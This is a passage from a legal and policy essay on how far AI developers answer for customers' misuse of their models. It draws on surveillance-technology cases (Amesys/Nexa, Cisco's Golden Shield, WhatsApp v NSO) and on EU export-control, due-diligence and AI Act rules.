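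Complicity also requires a grave enough crime. The Falun Gong practitioners listed seven violations, including torture, forced labour and forced disappearance. Surveillance itself was not on the list, and came into the case because the police used it to find their victims. If a security service exposed a journalist's sources but arrested no one, the journalist would have no similar violation to plead. Under the UN and OECD standards, however, the loss of privacy is enough to raise the question of the developer's involvement.

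### Amesys and Nexa in France

In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract to sell Libya technology for intercepting communications and analysing the data, as TRIAL International recounts in *Amesys and two of its executives*. Muammar Gaddafi's government allegedly used it to hunt down dissidents. When the government fell in August 2011, Wall Street Journal reporters entered an abandoned monitoring centre in Tripoli. They reported that Amesys had installed the centre and that training manuals with the company's name on them were still there.

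The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and a French partner organisation filed a criminal complaint that year. According to FIDH's *What are the facts behind the case?*, the Paris prosecutor's office opposed an investigation and appealed when a judge opened one anyway. The appeal failed in January 2013. In 2017 the magazine Télérama revealed that the company, by then called Nexa Technologies, had made a contract with Egypt in 2014, and the two organisations asked prosecutors to investigate that too.

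In June 2021 judges charged four executives of Amesys and Nexa with complicity in torture and, in the Egyptian case, in forced disappearances, as FIDH reported in *Surveillance & torture in Egypt & Libya* (2021). The judges also charged Amesys itself and, later that year, Nexa, according to News in 24's *French technology firm Nexa indicted for "complicity in torture and enforced disappearances"* (2021). Amnesty International called the charges "unprecedented", SecurityWeek reported. The Paris appeal court has since upheld the Libya charges against Amesys and its executives and ordered the investigation to continue, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

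English-language reports often call these charges "indictments", but they come earlier in the process than an American indictment. The investigating judges have found serious or consistent evidence of involvement and must still decide whether to send the case to trial. TRIAL International still listed Amesys as charged in April 2025, fourteen years after the first complaint.

No court has therefore explained how much the installation and training counted. Under the French test, supplying the system could be enough alone if it made the torture easier and Amesys knew that. The installation and training would mainly help to prove knowledge, because people who train a secret police force in person learn something about how it operates. Amesys could reply that France and other Western governments were also rebuilding relations with Gaddafi in 2007. That reply is much weaker for Egypt. By 2014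 judges had been investigating the Libyan sale for more than a year, so the people running the business knew what a government could be accused of doing with such a system.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Cisco's case never reached trial, so courts assumed the practitioners' allegations were true when deciding whether it could go ahead. The practitioners alleged that the Chinese Communist Party wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, that could track Falun Gong believers online, but Chinese engineers could not yet build one. Cisco campaigned for the work, they said, and its brochures at Beijing trade shows presented its services as useful in the party's struggle against Falun Gong. They said it won several contracts from 2001.

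Cisco's engineers in California then allegedly built a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity typical of Falun Gong believers, to help the system identify them. They also allegedly connected databases of believers for national, provincial and city police to use. The practitioners also alleged that Cisco added new signatures through its regular software upgrades, maintained the network, and trained police and agents of Office 610, the party body set up to persecute Falun Gong. The practitioners said the police used information from the system while torturing them.

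Some of the evidence comes from outside the lawsuit. According to a 2008 Cisco presentation reviewed by the Associated Press, the company's products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*).

The Ninth Circuit thought this was enough for the case to proceed. It gave the customising a lot of weight, because the practitioners said the police could not have found them without the Golden Shield, and a former Office 610 agent had called the technology "essential". Customising also makes it hard for a company to deny knowledge, since it can't write software to recognise Falun Gong believers without knowing whom its customer is looking for.

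Cisco objected that its tools had lawful uses. The judges accepted that police used the Golden Shield for some legitimate work, but did not think this made Cisco's help with the persecution any less substantial. Poison gas had also been sold for a lawful use, as a delousing agent. This is one of the more worrying parts of the judgment for AI developers, who can nearly always point to lawful uses. But the system in this case had features built for finding a persecuted group, which an ordinary model lacks.

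The judges also thought Cisco's help mattered more because China had no equivalent technology at the time. If a court measures the effect of help partly by how hard it was to get elsewhere, a developer has a better defence when its model is easily replaced, as with the fraudster who could have used any of four models. The most advanced developers would have the weakest defence when their models can do something no other model can.

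On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court of the United States, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), voted six to three to order the dismissal of the claims against the company on other grounds. The practitioners had sued under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners bring certain claims over violations of international law in American federal courts. In 2004 the Supreme Court had left judges a narrow power to recognise new kinds of claim under the statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, concluded that judges have no such power, because creating rights to sue is the job of Congress and because these cases draw courts into foreign policy. The majority left in place only three claims known in the eighteenth century, which concern safe conducts, ambassadors and piracy.

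One practitioner, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The Act allows claims against someone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight of the nine justices agreed that this wording does not cover people who only help the torturer.

Fifteen years after the practitioners first sued, Cisco won because they had no right to bring the claim. The ruling did not clear the company of wrongdoing. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting these crimes.

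Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* describes the litigation risk for multinational companies as largely gone. Sotomayor cited research showing that the risk had never been large: about 300 suits had been filed under the statute by 2022, and 52 had succeeded. But Barrett noted that many more claimants had obtained large settlements than had won a final judgment, so victims have also lost much of their leverage under federal law to negotiate a settlement. An American developer whose model helped a foreign government torture someone can still face claims under ordinary state law or in other countries, and Congress could create a new right to sue.

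### WhatsApp against NSO

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. In October 2019, WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO for using WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to more than 1,400 people in 20 countries, according to the digital rights organisation Access Now.

WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking computer hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service through its own conduct, so it did not need to show that NSO was anyone's accomplice. NSO had long maintained that its government customers operated Pegasus. WhatsApp argued from the evidence that a customer only had to enter the target's phone number and NSO's system did the rest. NSO also claimed the immunity from lawsuits that its government customers would have had, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim in 2021.

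In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. That October she ruled the punitive award excessive and cut it to $4 million, as Kovacs reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (2025). The final judgment was for $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). That total is ten times the compensation alone.

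She also issued a permanent injunction forbidding NSO to target WhatsApp's users. This probably worried NSO more than the money did, since it had told the court, in a filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that such an order could "put NSO's entire enterprise at risk". NSO appealed and asked Hamilton to suspend the injunction during the appeal. She refused in December, partly because NSO had not made a strong case that it would win, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegasus spyware* (2025). The appeal was still pending in May 2026, when Access Now and ten other organisations filed a brief supporting WhatsApp.

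The injunction has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court for alleged new attacks. Its evidence was a statement by a Meta investigator who had found 23 new accounts with technical signs that Meta associated with NSO. WhatsApp would not explain exactly how he had found them, because that would teach spyware companies to avoid detection. In October Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had not proved its case and had taken "a calculated risk" by giving so little detail, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026).

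NSO's conduct, at least as WhatsApp described it, comes closer to "cause" than to "contribute", because NSO's own system carried out the intrusion even though customers chose the targets. WhatsApp therefore did not have to address the difficult question of what NSO knew about each customer. The case did little for the people whose phones NSO's customers had attacked, because they were not parties to it and the damages belong to WhatsApp.

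### The EU's rule for unlisted surveillance products

These court cases began only after people had suffered harm. Export controls can stop a sale beforehand, without proof of a crime. In the EU, the main law is Regulation 2021/821, known as the Dual-Use Regulation because it covers products with both civilian and military uses. One annex lists products that companies may not export from the EU without an authorisation. These include certain systems for infecting devices with spyware and for intercepting mobile or internet traffic, so products like those of NSO and Amesys would often need an authorisation.

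Article 5 covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the list, because a list goes out of date as companies invent new products. An exporter needs an authorisation if the authorities tell it that an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that is aware "according to its due diligence findings" that an item is intended for such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require an authorisation. National governments may also require an authorisation when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

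The exporter's duty has a weakness, because a company that never investigates its buyer has no findings to act on. The European Commission tried to address this in guidelines it issued in October 2024. It interprets awareness as positive knowledge, so a mere possibility of abuse is not enough, but it expects exporters to actively gather enough information to assess the risk. This includes checking whether the product could be a cyber-surveillance item, how someone might misuse it, and who the buyer and final user are. Warning signs include marketing that promotes covert surveillance and reports that governments have misused similar products.

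This advice is close to what the OECD asks of companies, but it is not binding, so a court applying Article 5 could decide that an exporter who did not investigate was not "aware". The rule therefore falls somewhere between the knowledge required for complicity and the OECD's "could or should have known".

An exporter shouldn't treat the absence of a licence requirement as permission. Cisco argued that it was entitled to rely on American export rules, which at the time restricted sales to China of police equipment such as batons, helmets and shields but not of networking products. The Ninth Circuit replied that rules that don't deal with a product can't protect its seller from other laws. The UN Guiding Principles lead to the same result, since a company's responsibility under them goes beyond obeying the law.

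### Does Article 5 reach AI models?

Article 5 can apply to an AI developer only if the developer exports something. The definition of an export includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU and making it available electronically to people there. A developer in the EU that sends a copy of its model to a ministry outside the EU, to run on the ministry's own computers, is clearly exporting it.

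Whether access to a hosted model counts as an export is much less clear. A customer in Cairo can get answers from a model that stays on a server in Paris. On a broad reading, the developer has made its software available to someone outside the EU, but on a narrow reading it has provided a service and exported no software. The narrow reading seems more natural for an ordinary chatbot, because the customer never obtains a copy of the software to use elsewhere. But if it applied to every hosted product, a spyware company could avoid export controls by keeping its program on its own servers and sending customers only the stolen messages, which would defeat the purpose of Article 5.

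A model's answers can be software. If a customer asks for a program that sorts intercepted phone records and the model writes one, the program crosses the border even on the narrow reading. It isn't obvious that the developer should count as exporting a program it didn't know existed, and without that knowledge it would have nothing to report.

The definition of a cyber-surveillance item is a bigger obstacle. The item must be "specially designed" to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Under the Commission's guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's development, though it need not be the only use. A general-purpose model can analyse a stolen address book very well, but it almost certainly falls outside the definition because nobody developed it mainly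 for covert surveillance.

A customised version of a general-purpose model could count as a cyber-surveillance item. Suppose a developer trains a model on transcripts of tapped calls so that it can flag speakers who criticise the government, and sells it to an intelligence agency. The product's main purpose is covert surveillance, even though the same underlying model helps students with their homework. If a contractor built such a product from another developer's model, the contractor would be the exporter, and the model's developer might have no duty under Article 5.

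The system that Mali's consultant built with Claude also looks like a cyber-surveillance item. But the Dual-Use Regulation would cover Anthropic's part in it only if Anthropic had exported something from the EU. The regulation is more relevant to European developers such as Mistral, and to American developers that supply customers from European offices.

### How far the comparison with spyware goes

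A spyware company such as NSO has few customers, nearly all of them governments, and they all buy the product to spy on people. The company can investigate each customer before signing a contract, and it can expect the product to be used for spying. A large AI developer has millions of customers, most of whom are doing something harmless. A court could therefore infer a good deal about NSO's knowledge from a sale alone, but almost nothing about an AI developer's knowledge from the fact that someone has an API account.

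The US Supreme Court made much the same distinction in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US anti-terrorism law, because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The justices unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else, and knowing in general that terrorists were among their users did not make them accomplices to that attack. The justices added that the result might differ if a company provided its service in an unusual way.

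An AI developer whose ordinary API is abused by a fraudster is more like Twitter than Cisco. Its position becomes more like Cisco's with each step it takes to fit the model to the customer's purpose. Training the customer's officers, writing filters that recognise a particular group and updating them as the group changes its habits would all count against the developer in court, as they would under the UN and OECD standards. This lesson applies to AI better than the others because it does not depend on whether the original product was spyware, a router or a language model.

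The difficult cases involve help that looks routine, such as sending engineers to get a model working for a large customer. If the customer is a ministry and the project is called "public order analysis", the engineers will probably see what the model is analysing. A court may well treat what they learned as the company's own knowledge, even if nobody told the managers who approved the sale. Developers would be wise to give such engineers a way to report concerns and make someone responsible for acting on the reports.

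The comparison is most complicated for what happens after the sale. The developer of a hosted model processes every request on servers it runs or rents, much as NSO's system allegedly handled every attack. But NSO built its system to break into phones, whereas a developer whose model summarises a stolen document has not hacked anything. The two cases are more alike when a customer tells an AI agent to break into somebody's account and the agent does it from the developer's servers. Even then, the customer chose the target, and the developer will normally have forbidden such use and tried to block it. The developer would be in a much worse position if it had seen the same customer do this before and left the agent running.

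Hosting also affects what a developer knows. A seller may learn little about the targets of spyware that runs on a customer's own equipment, while a developer that hosts its model may have records of every request. If an automated filter flags an account for tracking dissidents but no employee looks at the flag, it is uncertain whether a court would find that the company *knew*. The OECD's test is easier to apply, because the company had the warning in its own system and should have read it.

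Where legal tests require actual knowledge, a developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by learning less. It could stop checking for misuse, or give a government a copy of the model to run on a closed network and never ask how it was used. A "could or should have known" test removes most of that advantage, so the non-binding standard is more demanding than the binding law on this point. Export controls could in principle apply to the closed-network case, since sending a copy abroad is an export, but under Article 5 that matters only if the developer designed the copy mainly for covert surveillance.

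A customer who breaks a developer's usage policy to spy on people harms the targets and also abuses the developer's servers, as happened to WhatsApp. The developer could sue for breach of contract and seek an order against further use. Spyware sellers never had reason to consider this form of leverage. It might work against an established surveillance contractor with assets and a reputation, but it would be nearly useless against an anonymous account holder. A developer that sued would also face the problem WhatsApp had in October 2026, because proving that a new account belongs to a banned customer may require the developer to reveal how it detects misuse.

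Courts have no real equivalent of the "directly linked" category. A seller that is not an accomplice and has broken no other law is not liable, even if it could easily have stopped its customer from doing further harm. The duty to use leverage in that situation comes only from the UN and OECD standards, unless a legislature writes it into law.

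## What EU due diligence law covers and leaves out

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns much of the UN and OECD scheme into law, including a duty on some companies to use their influence over a business partner that does harm on its own. The directive dates from 2024, and the EU cut it back in February 2026, before any company had to comply. It requires member states to pass national laws, which then bind companies.

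The directive's drafters were thinking mainly of raw materials and factories, and they left out most of what customers do with a product. Even the largest AI developers may therefore have no duties under the directive when somebody misuses their models.

### Which developers are in scope

Under the amended *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an EU company has due diligence duties only if it has more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million. *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called Omnibus I, raised them on the grounds that the largest companies have the most influence over their partners and the most resources for due diligence.

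A company from outside the EU is in scope if its EU turnover exceeds €1.5 billion, however few people it employs. The preamble to the original text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explains that the EU's legal concept of an employee is hard to apply abroad. A developer with 3,000 staff and €2 billion of EU sales would therefore be in scope if it were based in California but not if it were based in Paris.

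Alphabet, which owns Google, is easily large enough to be covered, with about $102 billion in revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have annual revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, so each would qualify with less than a tenth of its sales in the EU. France's Mistral had only a few hundred employees in 2025 and would probably stay out of scope even if its sales grew fast.

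These figures are only a guide, because a company must meet the test two years running and the duties do not start until 26 July 2029. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass laws implementing the duties. Turnover, which the EU treats as a proxy for a company's effects on the European market, is also a poor measure for developers that give away their model weights. A free model can have millions of European users and earn its developer almost nothing.

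### The three categories in legal language

The directive refers only to "causing" harm and does not use the words "contribute" or "directly linked". According to the 2024 preamble, this wording avoids confusion with existing terms in national law and covers the same situations.

| UN and OECD category | Wording in the directive | Remediation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company alone causes the harm | The company must provide it |
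| Contribute | The company and a subsidiary or business partner cause the harm jointly, through acts or omissions | The company must provide it |
| Directly linked | Only a business partner in the company's chain of activities causes the harm | Voluntary, though the company may use its influence to get the partner to provide it |

According to the preamble, a company jointly causes harm when it "substantially facilitates or incentivises" a partner to cause it, but minor or trivial contributions do not count. The EU therefore chose the OECD's version of the test over the UN's, which has no such threshold. The company and its partner need not be equally to blame.

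A company in scope must prevent or reduce harm that it has identified or *should have* identified. This gives it less reason to avoid looking for harm than the complicity tests that courts apply, most of which require actual knowledge. When choosing a response, the company must consider which of the three situations it is in, whose operations the harm arises in, and how much influence it has over the partner. Its options include seeking contractual promises from the partner, checking that the partner keeps them, and changing its own design and distribution practices.

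If those measures fail, the company must stop entering into or extending relationships connected with the harm. It must also suspend the existing relationship for the activities concerned, if the law governing the contract allows it. It may continue the relationship if suspension would clearly do more harm than the abuse itself. Under the 2024 preamble, a company was expected to end the relationship if the harm was severe and there was no reasonable prospect of improvement, but since Omnibus I the last resort has been suspension.

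The directive is slightly weaker than the OECD guidance on remedy by linked companies. The OECD expects a linked company to press the wrongdoer to compensate the victims, while under the directive the company "may" do so. A company that has caused harm, alone or jointly, must provide remediation in proportion to its part in the harm. Neither the directive nor the OECD gives a formula for working out that proportion.

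### Where the chain of activities ends

A company in scope must address harm arising from its own operations and those of its subsidiaries and the business partners in its "chain of activities". The definition is broad for suppliers but narrow for parties involved after the sale. Suppose a developer in scope sells API access to a contractor, which uses the model to profile protesters for an interior ministry.

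1. The contractor is a business partner, because it has a commercial agreement for the developer's services. But the developer only has to examine a partner's operations where they relate to the chain of activities.
2. The upstream part of the chain consists of work that goes into the product or service, such as designing it, supplying parts and developing it. A data-labelling firm belongs here. The contractor does not, since it contributes nothing to making the model.
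3. The downstream part consists of distributing, transporting and storing a *product*, when a partner does this for the company or on its behalf. The contractor is using the model, not distributing it, and is doing so for itself and its client.
4. API access is in any case more naturally a service than a product, because the model stays on the developer's servers. The 2024 preamble excludes whatever downstream partners do in relation to a company's services.

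The profiling therefore falls outside the chain, so the developer has no duty under these rules to investigate the contractor, press it to stop, or suspend its account. Under the UN and OECD standards, the developer would be at least linked to the harm and would have to use its leverage.

A downloadable model is easier to describe as a product. If a reseller distributes copies on the developer's behalf, the distribution is probably within the chain of activities. A claimant could argue that distribution includes choosing the buyers, and that the developer should therefore object if its reseller sells to a security service known for jailing journalists. But the definition leaves out what the security service does with its copy, because that is still use.

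The chain also excludes the distribution of products under EU export control once the authorities have approved the export. A model customised for covert surveillance might need an authorisation under the Dual-Use Regulation. If it got one, the developer would no longer have to examine how its partners distributed it. Under the preamble, exporters are expected to use their due diligence findings when complying with the export rules, but those rules deal mostly with the decision to export. An ordinary hosted model almost certainly isn't a cyber-surveillance item, so neither law does much about a customer who misuses it.

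The directive can still apply to misuse when the customer is a large company. In the OECD's example, Company A is an employer that used a monitoring system against a union. The directive would cover Company A's own operations if it met the size thresholds. The directive's list of rights includes the right to organise, and a company may not retaliate against workers for belonging to a union. A large employer would also have to consider harm done in making the AI it buys. The directive does not cover governments or small fraud rings.

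### Does unsafe design count as the developer's own operations?

The directive also covers harm arising from a company's own operations, a phrase it never defines, and this offers a way around the narrow definition of the chain. The developer itself trains the model, chooses its safeguards and decides whom to sell it to. If it releases a model that readily helps to track dissidents, a claimant could argue that the harm arises partly from those decisions, whether or not the customer is part of the chain. The UN human rights office used the same reasoning against the banks when it said that a bank's own activities include its decisions about clients.

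The text supports this argument more than one might expect. The preamble asks companies to prevent harm that they cause alone or jointly, "irrespective of whether third parties outside" the chain are also causing it. The articles on preventing and ending harm each list the three situations, but the words "in the chain of activities" appear only where a partner causes the harm alone, not where the company and a partner cause it jointly. A company may also have to change its design practices, and it must consult people whose rights its products directly affect.

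The best counterargument is that legislators chose to leave out the use of products. The European Commission's 2022 proposal covered use and disposal, but the final definition does not. That decision would mean very little if every harmful use could count as a failure of design. The preamble also describes better design as a way of addressing harm in the upstream and downstream parts of the chain, which are limited by the same narrow definition.

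The exclusion would still have some effect on the broader reading. A developer with sound safeguards would have no duty when a customer abused its model, because only the customer would have caused the harm, but a developer whose poor safeguards substantially facilitated the abuse would have jointly caused the harm. Whether a developer contributed to the harm or was only linked to it would then determine whether the directive applied, as well as who owed remedy.

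A court would probably prefer the narrower reading for most misuse of general-purpose models, because the legislators deliberately removed customers' use. The broader reading is more likely to succeed in a case like Company X's monitoring system, where the design itself made harm likely. It is weakest when the complaint is only that the developer failed to watch a customer closely enough. The Commission must issue general guidelines by July 2027 and could clarify the point in them. In its first review of the directive, due by July 2031, it must consider whether to revise the definition of the chain, return to the lower size limits and add special rules for high-risk sectors.

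### What winning that argument would be worth

If unsafe design did count, victims could turn to regulators with powers that National Contact Points lack. Each member state must have a supervisory authority that can demand information, carry out inspections and order a company to stop a breach or provide remediation. Anyone with objective reasons to suspect a breach can report it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

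The company itself must also have a complaints procedure open to people who are affected or have reasonable grounds to believe they might be. If a complaint is well founded, the company must treat the harm as identified and act on it. People who complain of actual or potential severe harm can ask to meet the company's representatives. An ordinary abuse form provides much less. But the procedure covers the same operations as the rest of the directive, so on the narrow reading a developer could reject the journalist's complaint because a customer's use of the model was outside the chain, though it would have to give its reasons.

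Omnibus I made compensation harder to get by removing the EU-wide rule on civil liability in the 2024 directive. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre credits that rule with giving more weight to victims' right to remedy. Each member state now decides whether a company is liable for failing to carry out due diligence. Where a state imposes liability, victims have a right to full compensation, though not to punitive damages, and must have at least five years to sue.

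The EU kept a rule that lets a claimant who presents a plausible case, and shows that the company holds further evidence, ask the court to order the company to disclose it. This could be especially useful in an AI case because a journalist could use it to seek the developer's logs, which no National Contact Point can demand. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect confidential information, so a request for every conversation on an account would probably fail.

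Companies and business partners that jointly cause damage are jointly and severally liable, subject to national law, so a victim can usually claim the full amount from whichever of them can pay. If a developer were liable alongside the fraud ring that took $1 million, and the ring counted as its business partner, the victims might recover the full sum from the developer, which would then have to pursue the fraudsters for their share.

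Another difficulty for victims outside Europe is that EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, even when a European court hears the case. The 2024 directive required member states to make their liability rules apply anyway, but Omnibus I made this optional. If a journalist sued a developer in a Paris court over harm in Mali, Malian law might therefore govern the claim.

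### French and German law

France and Germany passed due diligence laws before the EU did, and both laws concentrate on suppliers. The French duty of vigilance law, passed in 2017, applies to French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. These companies must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm from their own activities, the companies they control, and the suppliers and subcontractors they regularly work with. Victims can sue for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

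The law does not mention customers, but its reference to a company's own activities leaves room for the argument about design. Campaigners made a similar argument in 2023 when they sued BNP Paribas over its financing of fossil fuels. A claim about AI would have to be brought against a large French developer, and Mistral is far too small to qualify.

Germany's supply chain act has applied since 2024 to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany, including foreign companies with a branch there. The act defines the supply chain as everything from raw materials to delivery to the end customer, so it does not cover misuse after delivery. A breach of the act does not by itself give victims a right to damages. Both countries may now narrow their laws to match the directive, particularly by covering fewer companies.

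### What the AI Act requires instead

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the AI Act, is much more relevant to misuse. It applies without national implementing laws and regardless of a company's turnover. Most of its duties fall on "providers", which develop AI systems or models and put them on the market under their own name, and "deployers", which use AI systems for anything other than private purposes.

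The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess and manage the risks of such misuse. High-risk uses include many in policing, border control and employment. If a contractor turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system for the police, the contractor becomes that system's provider and takes on this duty. The model developer's main duty is to give the contractor the technical information it needs.

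Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Harm to fundamental rights can count as a systemic risk, but only if it has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread on a large scale. A security service's use of a model to trace one journalist's sources would be unlikely to qualify, especially outside the EU.

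A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter requires them to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Surveillance is not one of the four, although developers also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that following such a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, though developers can rely on it to help show that they have complied.

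That regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also added the EU's most direct rule on misuse. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending its system to produce such material, if that is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

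Providers must also respond when they learn that people are getting around the safeguards. The measures the EU considers reasonable depend partly on how the provider released the system, so they differ for providers of hosted services and open models. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

This standard is very close to the test for contributing to harm. It depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable, whether the safeguards were good enough and what the developer did after a warning. It also works for consumer apps, which fit the OECD's categories badly. A teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate at home is not a deployer, because the use is private, but the provider still needs safeguards. The ban does not give the classmate a right to compensation from the provider, which the regulation leaves to national law.

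The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or uses them. The Act still covers a system that the police also use for ordinary crime. The exclusion covers only systems, so a developer's duties for the underlying general-purpose model appear to continue. But the uses that worry human rights groups most, such as secret services tracking dissidents, will often fall outside the rules for high-risk systems. The due diligence directive has no equivalent exclusion, but it never requires business partners to disclose classified information.

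The 2026 changes delayed the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a note by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
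| Ban on systems producing non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as policing and employment | 2 December 2027, delayed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, delayed from August 2027 |
| Due diligence directive | 26 July 2029 |

### Duties that come with a role

A company can usually tell from what it makes and sells whether it is a provider, so it knows its duties before it has any customers. Those duties do not depend on proof of what it knew about a particular customer. Under the UN and OECD standards, a developer also has some duties in advance, but whether it contributed to a harm depends on the facts of that harm, including the customer's record and the developer's response to warnings.

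Duties assigned by role are much easier to enforce, because a regulator can test a model's safeguards without finding out who bought it. The complaint against Gamma stalled over the question of who had bought its product.

But duties based on a developer's role depend little on who its customers are. Suppose two developers have equally powerful models, and one sells only to retailers while the other sells to a secret police force. Both have the same basic duties under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Under the OECD's test, the second developer would need to be far more careful and would be much more likely to owe the victims a remedy. The AI Act imposes no general duty on developers to compensate people their customers harm, however much the developers knew.

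The ban on intimate images combines the two approaches. A company has a duty to act because of its role as provider, and the standard it must meet depends on what misuse is foreseeable and what it has done about it. This rule was easier to write than one for surveillance would be, because nobody needs to make fake nude images of someone who has not agreed, whereas police may have lawful reasons to analyse phone records.

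Omnibus I generally bars member states from adding to the core due diligence duties, but it allows stricter rules for specific products, services or situations, partly to address new risks. A country could try to require developers to vet security services before selling them a model for surveillance. The rule would have to be narrow, because Omnibus I does not allow separate due diligence rules for an entire sector, and it could not conflict with the AI Act.

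## Misuse by API customers and individual users

Because EU law leaves such gaps, a developer's duties towards people harmed by ordinary misuse still come mainly from the UN and OECD standards. Under both, a developer can be directly linked to harm only through a business relationship. It isn't always clear which users have one with the developer, because people reach AI models in many ways, including with a stolen password.

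### Who counts as a business relationship

Under the OECD Guidelines, a company's business relationships include organisations that receive, license, buy or use its products, but generally not individuals acting for private purposes. Under the UN Guiding Principles, they include business partners, entities in the company's value chain and any other entity directly linked to its products. The Principles don't specify whether a private person is an "entity", though BSR assumes that one is.

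| Who uses the model | OECD Guidelines | UN Guiding Principles |
|---|---|---|
| API customer | Yes, if it is an organisation | Yes, if it is an organisation; unclear for individuals |
| The API customer's own users | Organisations yes, private individuals generally no | Organisations yes, individuals unclear |
| Free user | Same as a paying user | Same as a paying user |
| Reseller's client | Organisations yes, even without a direct contract | Organisations yes, even without a direct contract |
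| Someone using a stolen account | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Someone who downloads open weights | Organisations probably, private individuals generally no | Unclear |

A user's purpose helps determine whether they are a business relationship or a consumer, but payment makes no difference. A marketing firm on a free plan is a business relationship, while a private person with an expensive subscription is still a consumer. The developer often can't tell what a user's purpose is.

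The OECD's distinction fits criminals poorly. A fraudster with a personal account is not a company, but is hardly acting for private purposes either, since fraud is their living. It makes sense to treat people who misuse a model for profit as business relationships, because otherwise a fraud ring could change the developer's responsibility by registering a company.

Suppose a teenager harasses a classmate using an app that is built on an API and has almost no safeguards. The teenager is not a business relationship of the model's developer, but the app maker is, and it has probably contributed to the harassment. The developer is then at least linked to the harm through the app maker, and should press it to improve the app. If the teenager had used the developer's own well-protected app instead, the developer would not count as involved at all under the OECD Guidelines. This difference is odd,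 but it has some logic, because the app maker is a business whose conduct the developer can change.

The classmate may not know which of the two companies to approach. When remedy requires several companies in the chain to cooperate, BSR recommends that a single point of contact coordinate it, so that the companies can't just blame one another.

### Access with a stolen key

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that people were making illicit images through its Azure OpenAI service, which gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's models. They were using other customers' API keys, the codes that identify an account. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that they had scraped the keys from public websites. Microsoft revoked the first key, but more soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network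 abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group also altered the service's capabilities and resold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft sued in December 2024.

The people who made the images had no agreement with Microsoft and used keys stolen from its customers. The customers' accounts arguably link Microsoft to the harm. A linked company is supposed to influence the party doing the harm, but Microsoft had no contract with the thieves that it could threaten to end. It could urge its customers to guard their keys better, which would help prevent future thefts but would not change the thieves' conduct.

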